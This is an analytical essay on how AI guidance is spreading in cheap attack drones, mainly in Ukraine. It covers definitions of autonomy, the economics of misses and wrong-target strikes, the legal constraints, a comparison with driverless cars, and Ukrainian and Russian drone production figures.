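# How fast autonomous weapons scale when error tolerance is high

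## Small attack drones and the degrees of autonomy

Small attack drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry an explosive charge to a target and usually destroy themselves when they strike. Because they are cheap and their users expect most of them to fail, armies may adopt AI guidance in bulk before it is very reliable. In interviews for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Ukrainian operators said that most missions with small, low-cost drones succeed only about 10 to 15 percent of the time. Very skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. A car that completed only one trip in seven would be unacceptable, but guidance software with that success rate could still be an improvement in a weapon that already fails on most missions under human control.

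### The machines

The most common of these weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies while wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the price at $300 to $400. Crews mainly fly the drone into a vehicle, a trench or a person, where it explodes, but they also adapt the same airframe to drop bombs, scout or relay radio signals.

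Long-range attack drones have wings and fly tens to thousands of kilometres. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that costs up to $50,000 and that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's models have hit targets more than 1,500 kilometres from the front line. Typically, people choose the destination and load the route before launch, rather than steering the drone in flight as an FPV pilot does.

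Shahed attacks led to the development of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. One Ukrainian model, the Sting, costs about $2,500, whereas a Patriot missile that does the same job costs more than $3 million. Just Security reports that a two-person crew brought down 23 Shaheds with Stings in a single engagement one night in March 2026. On land, robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes shoot.

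### How drones came to dominate the war in Ukraine

FPV drones appeared at the front in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells and needed another way to hit targets a few kilometres away. Three years later, officials credited them with most of the damage. A January statement by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), attributes 60 percent of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave a figure of about 95 percent for drones of all types, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) credits drones with roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

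These numbers measure different things. The council counted losses, Fedorov counted strikes, and CSIS counted missions, most of which may fail. Suppose, for illustration, that drones flew 80 of every 100 missions and succeeded in 15 percent of them, while half of the other 20 missions succeeded. Drones would then account for 12 of the 22 successes, or about 55 percent, despite flying 80 percent of the missions.

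There are other reasons to be cautious about the 60 percent figure. Ukraine is a party to the war, wants foreign money for its drone industry, and now sells drones abroad. The council published no count behind the figure and did not specify whether "losses" meant soldiers, vehicles or both. A drone also sends back video of its approach, which a shell does not, so any tally that relies on footage probably overstates drones' share. Drones may well do more of the killing now than any other weapon, but their exact share is much less certain.

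### The pilot's link, and what jamming does to it

An FPV drone is hard to fly because the pilot has to control its tilt, turn and engine power by hand all the way to the target, whereas an ordinary camera drone hovers by itself when the pilot lets go of the controls. The video can also arrive late. CSIS heard of delays of two to three seconds, in which time a truck going 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

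All of this depends on a radio link that carries video from the drone to the pilot and commands back to the drone. A jammer disrupts that link by broadcasting strong radio energy on the frequencies the drone uses, so that the drone can no longer pick out its pilot's signal from the noise. The pilot may lose the picture, the controls or both. Satellite navigation can be jammed in the same way, which leaves the drone unable to determine its position.

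CSIS found that Russian forces use portable jammers to protect valuable vehicles or positions within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and large installations to disrupt signals across much wider areas. Ukrainian units also jam their own side's drones by accident. Hills and buildings can block the signal too, most easily when the drone flies low to attack. The operator's link to the drone is therefore weakest in the last few hundred metres, where steering matters most.

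Fibre-optic drones avoid radio interference without AI, because their video and commands travel through a thin cable that unwinds behind them. The other solution is to have software on the drone do some of the pilot's work.

The need for trained crews is a second reason to make drones more autonomous, and it would remain even without jamming. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical strike by one FPV drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who approves the attack. Factories can produce drones much faster than armies can train these crews.

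### The ladder of autonomy

"Autonomy" covers several different jobs that software can take over from a person. It helps to set them out as a ladder.

| Degree | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries out the pilot's commands | Flies, navigates, finds the target and strikes it |
| Stabilised flight | Keeps the drone level and on a steady course | Sets the course, finds the target and strikes it |
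| Navigation without satellites | Works out the drone's position from its own sensors, usually a camera | Sets the destination and picks the target |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to the target | Picks the target |
| Self-targeting | Finds, selects and attacks a target | Decides where and when to launch, and against what sort of target |
| Coordinated groups | Shares out routes and targets among several drones | Sets the group's task, and may or may not pick the targets |

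A drone can have one autonomous function without the others, so the degrees of autonomy don't quite form a ladder. An FPV drone can have terminal guidance but no means of navigating without satellites. A long-range attack drone may cross hundreds of kilometres with no pilot and never search for a target. Coordination is also separate, since a group of drones could divide up the flying while a person makes every choice of target.

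CSIS found, in a study covering the war to the end of 2024, that drones in Ukraine were using terminal guidance in combat and that software was detecting vehicles and people in drone video. Coordinated groups of drones were still limited to small experiments. Ground robots lagged behind aircraft in autonomy, and few Ukrainian companies had tried to make them navigate by themselves.

The most important step, from terminal guidance to self-targeting, may be technically small. Software that marks a tank on the pilot's screen already does much of what is needed to select it as a target. The two capabilities are also easy to confuse. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, applies "last mile" autonomy, a common trade name for terminal guidance, both to weapons that make the final choice of target within limits that people set beforehand and to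 weapons that act alone only if the link to the operator fails. An army could buy drones with this fallback to counter jamming and so acquire self-targeting weapons, even if it seldom used them that way.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most commonly cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can stop it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, likens semi-autonomous weapons to today's precision-guided weapons.

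Whether a drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who chooses the target, not on how long it flies alone or how clever its software is. The Department of Defense explicitly lists terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a pilot marks one tank on the screen and the drone completes the attack, but the same drone is autonomous if the crew sends it into an area to hit any tank of that model it can find.

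Some homing weapons pick up their target only after launch. They remain semi-autonomous as long as their crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the sensor's view. Two identical drones can therefore belong in different categories if their crews use them differently, and inspecting the drones would not show which is which.

The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, so a drone that drops into an empty field is a different and much less serious kind of failure.

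Ukraine has no legal or official definition of autonomy in weapons. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean "uncrewed", or to mean that a machine has some basic function such as self-navigation. But an uncrewed machine can still be entirely under human control. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first fully uncrewed operation of the war, and people steered every machine by remote control.

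Americans can be loose with the word too. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled the Autonomous Warfare Command, though its purpose is to unite and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Even specialists can seem inconsistent. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and, a few pages apart, that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both could be true if "end-to-end" means a drone that takes a goal and plans everything itself, and "fully autonomous" means one that picks its own target, which is all the directive requires.

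Scholars have criticized the American definition as too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat it as the standard view, broadly shared by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and point out that it covers missiles that have homed in on radar transmitters for decades. It even covers landmines, though a separate clause excludes them from the directive's scope. A definition can also be too narrow. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had none.

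The American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 text in November, though. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 test is useful for counting such weapons because it separates drones that pick their targets from drones that merely fly without a crew. The term "self-targeting drone" makes this distinction clearer than "autonomous" does.

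### Three meanings of scaling

Claims that autonomous weapons are "scaling" run together three kinds of growth.

Ukraine went from a few thousand FPV drones in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. Factories could have achieved this increase without any changes to the drones' software.

The share of drones with some stated degree of autonomy can rise. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, and the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that year. The purchase equaled about half of one percent of that production, and most of the AI features fell well short of self-targeting.

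More users can adopt the weapons. Russia has tried to copy Ukraine's way of making drones, the United States has built its own version of the Shahed, and Ukraine has opened ten weapons export offices across Europe.

Drone output per user, the autonomous share of that output and the number of users multiply together. If one army's output tripled while the autonomous share rose from 0.5 to 5 percent, its yearly supply of drones with that degree of autonomy would grow thirtyfold, and a second army doing the same would double the total. But the three need not grow together, because parts and factory space limit output, software and trust in it limit the autonomous share, and money and know-how limit the number of users. A tenfold rise in a country's yearly production of remote-controlled drones is therefore not by itself evidence that its weapons are becoming more autonomous.

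## How much error a cheap weapon can bear

A one-way drone that misses wastes the money spent on it and its crew's time. Guidance software doesn't have to be very good for an army to gain by fitting it, and the minimum performance can be calculated from the drone's price and hit rate. Striking the wrong people does harm unrelated to the drone's price, and most armies can tolerate far fewer such strikes than misses.

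### The price of a miss

If one drone costs c and has a hit rate of p, a crew needs 1/p launches on average to get one hit, so the average cost per hit is c/p. With a $400 drone and a 15 percent hit rate, one hit takes about 6.7 launches and costs about $2,670.

Now add a guidance module that costs m and changes the hit rate to p′. Each drone costs c + m, and each hit costs (c + m)/p′. The module pays for itself if this is less than c/p, which means that

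p′ > p(1 + m/c).

A $75 module on the same drone breaks even at a hit rate of 0.15 × (1 + 75/400), or 17.8 percent, which is about three more hits per hundred launches than without it. If the module raised the hit rate to 75 percent, roughly the figure Ukrainian interviewees gave CSIS, each hit would cost about $630.

The gain is smaller where pilots are already good. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a higher starting point, with AI raising the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. In the table, the drone still costs $400 and the module $75, and only the hit rates vary.

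| Hit rate before and after | Cost per hit before | Cost per hit after | Break-even hit rate | Highest module price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to 75% | $2,670 | $630 | 17.8% | $1,600 |
| 30% to 80% | $1,330 | $590 | 35.6% | $670 |
| 50% to 80% | $800 | $590 | 59.4% | $240 |

The last column is c(p′/p − 1), the module price at which the saving disappears. A unit whose pilots hit half the time needs software that hits on about six launches in ten to gain anything. Units with less accurate pilots can therefore benefit from inaccurate software sooner than elite units can.

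The break-even improvement in hit rate is even smaller for expensive drones, because the fraction m/c shrinks as the drone's price rises. A $75 module on a $50,000 long-range drone would pay for itself by raising the hit rate from 15 percent to 15.02 percent. The advantage of a cheap drone is that its user can afford to test whether the software works. A hundred trial launches cost $47,500 with the small drone and about $5 million with the large one.

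The price of the drone leaves out the crew's time and the danger they face. Counting these makes each launch more expensive and the module a smaller share of the total, which lowers the break-even. But a hit does not always destroy the target, and software may hit less precisely than a pilot. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces expect autonomous navigation to bring a drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not to a specific point on it. If half of a pilot's hits destroyed the target but only 40 percent of the software's did, the break-even would rise from 17.8 to 22.3 percent.

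The expected value of a launch, pV, also has to exceed its cost, c, where p is the hit rate and V is what the target is worth to the user. The hit rate therefore has to exceed c/V. Against a target worth $10,000, a $475 drone needs a hit rate above 4.75 percent. Its user would still gain if 95 of every 100 drones failed, as long as the failures did no harm.

### Salvos, and mistakes that drones share

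Crews can make up for a low hit rate by sending several drones at one target. If each drone hits or misses independently, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the hit rate. Reaching at least a 90 percent chance takes 15 drones at a hit rate of 0.15 but only two at 0.75. In the example above, the 15 drones cost $6,000 and the two cost $950.

This fits what CSIS heard in Ukraine, where guided drones can often achieve with one or two launches what used to take eight or nine. At a 15 percent hit rate, eight or nine launches give a 73 to 77 percent chance of at least one hit, about the same as one launch at a 75 percent hit rate.

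It is fair to assume that drones flown by human pilots fail independently, apart from jamming, which can stop every radio-controlled drone that approaches, but the assumption is poor for drones flown by software. Scharre points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that thousands of people across a battlefield are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, whereas a flaw in one copy of a program is probably in all the others. Camouflage that hides a tank from one autonomous drone will probably hide it from the next one running the same program.

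Suppose the target or the weather causes the software to fail in 15 percent of attacks, and every drone in the salvo then misses. In the remaining attacks each drone hits 88 percent of the time, so the average hit rate is still 75 percent. Two drones now have an 84 percent chance of at least one hit, compared with the 94 percent given by the formula. Adding more drones cannot raise that chance above 85 percent. More generally, if a shared failure occurs with probability f, the chance of success cannot exceed 1 − f.

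Correlated errors among drones don't change the average cost per hit over many targets. But an average measured in one place or season may not hold in another. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that operators cannot consistently spot these failures in real time. Scharre describes image-recognition networks that labelled pictures resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

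An enemy will look for such weaknesses. Both sides in Ukraine already use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, according to CSIS. If the enemy found a disguise that cut the hit rate from 75 to 10 percent, the cost per hit would rise from $630 to $4,750, well above the $2,670 for a drone without the module. Every drone with that software would start missing more often at once, and the problem would last until developers retrained the software.

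Using several different programs would help if they had different weaknesses. Two programs that each failed on 15 percent of targets, for unrelated reasons, would both fail on only about 2 percent. But CSIS found that Ukrainian developers increasingly build on existing open-source vision models, so their programs' failures may well overlap. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) explains that redundancy can itself cause accidents, because extra components interact in unforeseen ways and people take more risks when they trust the backup.

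### Strikes on the wrong target

Let q be the wrong-target rate, and let H be the harm of one such strike, in the same units as V. A launch pays if pV − qH exceeds c, so the highest wrong-target rate the user can tolerate is

q = (pV − c)/H.

The guided drone in the earlier example costs $475, has a hit rate of 75 percent and attacks a target worth $10,000. The expected gain from a launch, before subtracting any harm, is $7,500 − $475 = $7,025. If H, the cost of a wrong strike to the user, is $100,000, the tolerable rate of wrong strikes is about 7 percent. Raising H to $10 million lowers that rate to about 0.07 percent, even though the drone and its software are unchanged.

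Making the drone free would raise that 0.07 percent only to 0.075 percent, and a perfect hit rate would raise it only to about 0.1 percent. A low price makes misses tolerable but barely raises the tolerable rate of strikes on wrong targets. Even at 0.07 percent, a million launches would produce about 700 such strikes.

The value of a new guidance module depends on how it compares with the pilot it replaces, who also makes mistakes. In the example, raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent is worth $6,000 a launch, or $5,925 after paying for the module. If H, the cost of a wrong strike, is $10 million, the module is no longer worth buying once it adds more than about six wrong strikes per 10,000 launches. It could also reduce wrong strikes, which would add to its value. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the US National Security Commission on Artificial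 Intelligence (NSCAI), calls misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements and argues that more accurate AI recognition could make it rarer.

The same software can have very different wrong-target rates in different places, because the rate depends on who is in view. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. In the first 30 days of combat, the batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, which a Pentagon task force called a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". At that ratio, a system that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile would raise four false alarms for every real one, so 80 percent of its alarms would be wrong. By the same logic, a drone searching a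 trench line that civilians left years ago has few people it could wrongly target, apart from its own side's soldiers.

### The legal objection

Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, each attack must distinguish military objectives from civilians, be proportionate and follow feasible precautions (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The law of war does not excuse civilian deaths just because the target is valuable enough. Because the rules apply to each attack, an army cannot defend itself by citing its average error rate. If it kept its wrong-target rate at 0.07 percent over a million launches, it could still have broken the law in some of them.

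Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It limits attacks on lawful targets and never permits anyone to aim at civilians. American forces also use what *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes as a Non-combatant Casualty Value, a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. This threshold also limits harm rather than setting how much harm a given military gain justifies. *Warfare* (2026) goes further and concludes that an army could not use an autonomous weapon unless the machine could understand the context and tell appropriate targets from inappropriate ones.

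The formula can describe the user's incentive if H measures the user's loss from a wrong strike, not the value of the victim's life, but it cannot show that a strike is lawful or right. H is high for an army that prosecutes unlawful killings and depends on foreign support. It may be zero or negative for a group that wants to terrorise civilians, in which case the formula sets no upper limit on q. Even with the same drone, only the army would have a reason to wait for better software before letting it choose its own targets.

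### Six kinds of error

A single failure rate hides these differences, so it helps to separate the errors by what they cost the user.

| Error | What happens | What it costs the user | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | The drone hits nothing of value, or hits a decoy | One drone | High |
| Dud | The drone arrives but does not explode | One drone | High |
| Wrong object | The drone hits a civilian vehicle, a building or other property that is not a target | The damage, and anger at it | Limited |
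| Friendly soldier | The drone attacks its own side | Lives, and the troops' trust in the weapon | Very low |
| Civilian | The drone attacks someone the law protects | Legal liability, and support at home and abroad | Very low where the user answers to law or opinion |
| Failure to abort | The drone attacks after its user has changed their mind | Anything from one drone to a broken ceasefire | Low |

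UNIDIR similarly distinguishes failures from accidents. A failure is a loss of intended function, and an accident is a failure that harms people the user did not mean to harm, or harms people at an unintended time or place. Misses and duds are usually failures but not accidents, although an unexploded drone can kill someone who finds it later. The low success rates that Ukrainian operators quote do not show how many failed missions harmed the wrong people.

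A weapon may fail to abort an attack on a target that was correct at launch but no longer is. While a drone is on its way to a vehicle, the crew may surrender or friendly troops may capture the vehicle. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for a radar, and its operators may be unable to recall it. The longer a weapon searches, the more time there is for circumstances to change. It also covers more ground, which makes it more likely to find something it should not attack.

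A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit at most one wrong target. A reusable armed aircraft with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. Other single-use drones are also limited to one wrong target each, but if a thousand of them shared a flaw that made friendly vehicles look hostile, they could attack a thousand friendly vehicles before anyone corrected the software. Scharre calls this danger mass fratricide. The formula for q understates it because q is an average, so it comes out the same whether a thousand wrong strikes happen in one afternoon or over ten years, though no army would see these as equally bad.

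### The comparison with driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Regardless of fault, they were in 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 95 percent fewer, or about three such crashes instead of the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

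Analysts point out that Waymo's record comes only from pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every company still relies on remote staff to help its cars. But even if the staff deserve some of the credit, Waymo's cars and staff together have had one serious crash in roughly 90 million miles.

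The car's figure counts injuries, while the drone's 85 percent failure rate counts mostly wasted flights, so comparing them doesn't show that armies are millions of times more tolerant of error than car passengers. A car's equivalent of a miss is a ride that ends early with the car stopped at the kerb.

The drone's main advantage is that its most common mistakes rarely hurt anyone its user cares about. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, sorted California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause. In half of them, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another vehicle hit it from behind. A third followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed detections accounted for 10 percent and bad plans for 7 percent. A self-targeting drone that fails to notice a person misses a target, whereas a car can run that person over. But the kind of false detection that makes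 a car brake could make a drone attack.

Cummings ranks weapons run by generative AI as riskier than self-driving cars because errors in weapons can do more harm. That ranking is compatible with a high tolerance for misses, but it is a good reason not to extend the same tolerance to other errors.

Cars and drones also differ in how much testing they need. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate of American drivers since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so that distance is barely enough to show that driverless cars kill fewer people.

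An army could learn in a day that guidance saves money and still not know months later how often the guidance picks the wrong target. A large improvement in hit rate shows up almost immediately. A drone with a 75 percent hit rate would score at least six hits in ten flights about 90 percent of the time, while a drone that still hit 15 percent of the time would do so in about one of every 700 such tests. But a low wrong-target rate is hard to demonstrate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.07 percent, an army would need about 4,300 flights without a single wrong strike, and it would have to start again whenever the software or the surroundings changed much.

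### Whether armies accept more failure

The Diplomat's *Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution* (2021) argues that there is "no reason why a higher failure rate would be more acceptable" to military decision-makers than to civilian regulators. It also argues that military robots would either do repetitive jobs in surroundings as complex as a city street or face fast and unpredictable combat.

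The arithmetic supports this for expensive machines. The Diplomat was discussing drones that replace combat aircraft and large uncrewed vessels that hunt submarines. An army that lost a $10 million aircraft on every fourth mission would pay an average of $2.5 million per mission in losses alone, which almost no target on an ordinary battlefield would justify.

Armies will use cheap drones that often fail. Ukrainian units keep flying FPV missions even though most of them fail. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program will spend $1.1 billion over two years, and the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, says it wants a massive fleet of low-cost, expendable one-way attack drones. A buyer can accept losses and still prefer drones that miss less, and the department plans to buy about 60,000 from the best performers in a competition, according to Harper (2026)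 in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*.

The Pentagon's stated policy has also moved away from caution. In a January memorandum on military AI, the Department of War (2026) said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" to remove. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this policy measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability. This is a little unfair, because the memorandum also orders measures of "mission impact". The memorandum covers everything from office software to battle planning, so it is weaker evidence about drones than the purchases are.

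The Diplomat has a stronger case about errors that kill the user's own people. After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army restricted crews' use of the system's automatic mode. Brookings reports that the Army's manual now allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews still typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, because these arrive so fast and letting one through could be disastrous. This leaves some risk to friendly pilots, since one of the aircraft lost in 2003 was a US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot battery had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

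## How many drones are built and what they cost

Ukraine will probably make between 7 and 10 million drones in 2026, most of them FPV drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in the same year. The Ukrainian range is wide partly because officials and reporters use "production" to mean drones that factories finished, drones the army received, drones factories could make if someone ordered them, or drones the government hopes to have.

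### Ukraine's numbers

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are fairly consistent. *Game of drones*, from OSW, a state-funded research centre in Warsaw, puts Ukraine's 2024 output at about 2.2 million drones of all types. Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026) cites a Defence Ministry figure of more than 4 million for 2025. About 3 million of these were FPV drones. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the army expected to receive that many by the end of the year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, which implies about 1.2 million FPV drones in 2024.

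The number for 2022 is much less certain. Just Security estimates 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones, while Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says Ukraine made only a few hundred drones of any kind. The two figures contradict each other. Volunteers built many of the early drones in home workshops, which a count based on factories or state orders would have missed.

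Sources disagree by millions on how many drones Ukraine will make in 2026. In April the Defence Ministry planned to make more than 7 million. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and would make 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) describes the 10 million as output in its headline but as capacity in its text. In November Meduza still reported about 7 million. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Ukraine had allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones. In РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting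 bombers, winged drones and interceptors.

Zelensky's 10 million makes most sense as a yearly rate that factories had reached, or could reach, by the summer. It fits the National Security and Defense Council's claim in January that Ukraine could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Meduza's 7 million may repeat the spring plan. The 9 million figure is for purchases, and some of those drones may come from abroad or arrive in 2027. Firsov gave no source for the higher estimate.

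In October the Defence Ministry released three more figures that are easy to misread. According to its statement in Укрінформ's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026), deliveries of FPV drones had risen 3.7-fold, an increase of 270 percent. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, wrongly gives this as a 370 percent rise in production. The ministry also said that this year's contracts for FPV drones were 54 percent above the total for all of 2025. Deliveries could hardly have outgrown orders by so much, so the 3.7 probably compares the same months of each year. The third figure, a 300 percent increase over 2025 in drones ordered, excludes FPV drones, as the procurement agency explained in РБК-Україна's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* (2026).

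### Russia's numbers

Almost every available figure for Russia comes from Ukraine, which has good reason both to study its enemy's factories and to alarm its donors. In April Ukraine's General Staff estimated that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026)). That implies about 4 million in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence later gave Bloomberg a figure of 7.3 million.

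On November 18 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, passed on a larger Ukrainian forecast that Russia would use about 10 million drones in 2026 and 20 million in 2027. The forecast covers drones of every type and counts drones used, not drones made. Russian state television reported from the same briefing that the EU planned to supply Ukraine with up to 20 million drones in 2027 (Мулько, 2026, *Евросоюз планирует поставить Украине до 20 млн дронов в 2027 году*). However, a long quotation from the commissioner in *20 миллионов дронов* (Билык, 2026) shows that he was referring to Russian drones. The state television version is almost certainly a mistake or a distortion.

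Some of the Ukrainian claims are hard to reconcile with each other. Just Security reports that Ukraine makes six to nine times as many drones per person of working age as Russia does. But if Ukraine made 3 million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia, with four or five times as many people, made 4 million, Ukraine's output per person would be only three or four times Russia's. The General Staff put Ukraine ahead in strike drones on the battlefield in April, by 1.3 to 1. Ukraine may have overtaken Russia early in 2026, or one of the estimates of Russian output may be too high.

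| Country | Period | Drones covered | Number | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2022 | FPV | 3,000–5,000 | Output | Just Security |
| Ukraine | 2024 | FPV | About 1.2 million | Deliveries, inferred from growth in 2025 | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine | 2024 | All types | About 2.2 million | Output | OSW |
| Ukraine | 2025 | FPV | About 3 million | Deliveries | Euromaidan Press |
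| Ukraine | 2025 | All types | Over 4 million | Output | Wall |
| Ukraine | January 2026 | FPV | Over 8 million a year | Capacity | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| Ukraine | 2026 | All types | Over 7 million | Plan, from April | Wall |
| Ukraine | July 2026 | All types | 10 million a year | Claimed output, probably capacity | Struck-Feshchenko |
| Ukraine | 2026 | All types | 9 million | Funded purchases | Kryzhanivska |
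| Ukraine | 2026 | FPV | 8–9 million | One soldier's estimate of output | РБК-Україна |
| Russia | 2025 | FPV | About 4 million | Output, inferred from the 2026 plan | RBC-Ukraine |
| Russia | 2026 | FPV | Over 7 million | Plan, as estimated by Ukraine | RBC-Ukraine |
| Russia | 2026 | All types | About 10 million | Ukrainian forecast of use | Билык |
| Russia | 2027 | All types | About 20 million | Ukrainian forecast of use | Билык |

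### How fast output has grown

If output grows by a factor of g in a year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

| Series | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, FPV, 2022 to 2024 | 240- to 400-fold over two years | About 3 months |
| Ukraine, FPV, 2024 to 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ukraine, all types, 2024 to 2025 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| Ukraine, all types, 2025 to 2026, if it makes 7 million | 1.75-fold | 15 months |
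| Ukraine, all types, 2025 to 2026, if it makes 10 million | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Russia, FPV, 2025 to 2026, if it meets the plan | 1.75-fold | 15 months |

Growth slowed sharply once Ukraine was making drones by the million. The data for 2022 are poor, but even if the true figure for that year were ten times higher, the first doubling time would be about five months, still well short of nine. A few workshops can increase output tenfold by hiring more people and ordering more parts, but a country already making millions of drones needs new factories, new suppliers and a much larger budget to do the same.

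It is less clear that growth slowed again in 2026. The plan for 2026 was a 1.75-fold rise in drones of all types, almost the same as the 1.8-fold rise in 2025. The slowdown looks steep only when the plan is compared with the 2.5-fold rise in 2025 deliveries of FPV drones, which are just one type. If Ukraine makes 9 or 10 million drones in 2026, growth will have sped up. Even under the plan, the number of drones added each year would rise, from about 1.8 million in 2025 to 3 million in 2026.

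### What the drones cost

| Class | Price of one drone |
|---|---|
| FPV drone, radio-controlled | $300–400, or about $1,000 for some special missions |
| Fibre-optic drone | More than a radio-controlled FPV drone |
| Interceptor drone | Under $2,000 to $2,500 |
| Ground robot | About $17,000 on average in 2025 |
| Long-range attack drone | Up to $50,000 for a Shahed, and up to $400,000 for the dearest Ukrainian models |

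The $1,000 drone price comes from Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine used 117 FPV drones, worth about $117,000 in total, against bomber bases deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft. The lower interceptor price comes from the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that pays for interceptors. The ground robot price is an average based on Euromaidan Press's report that the army received nearly 15,000 robots in 2025 and the Kyiv School of Economics' estimate that the market that year was $252 million.

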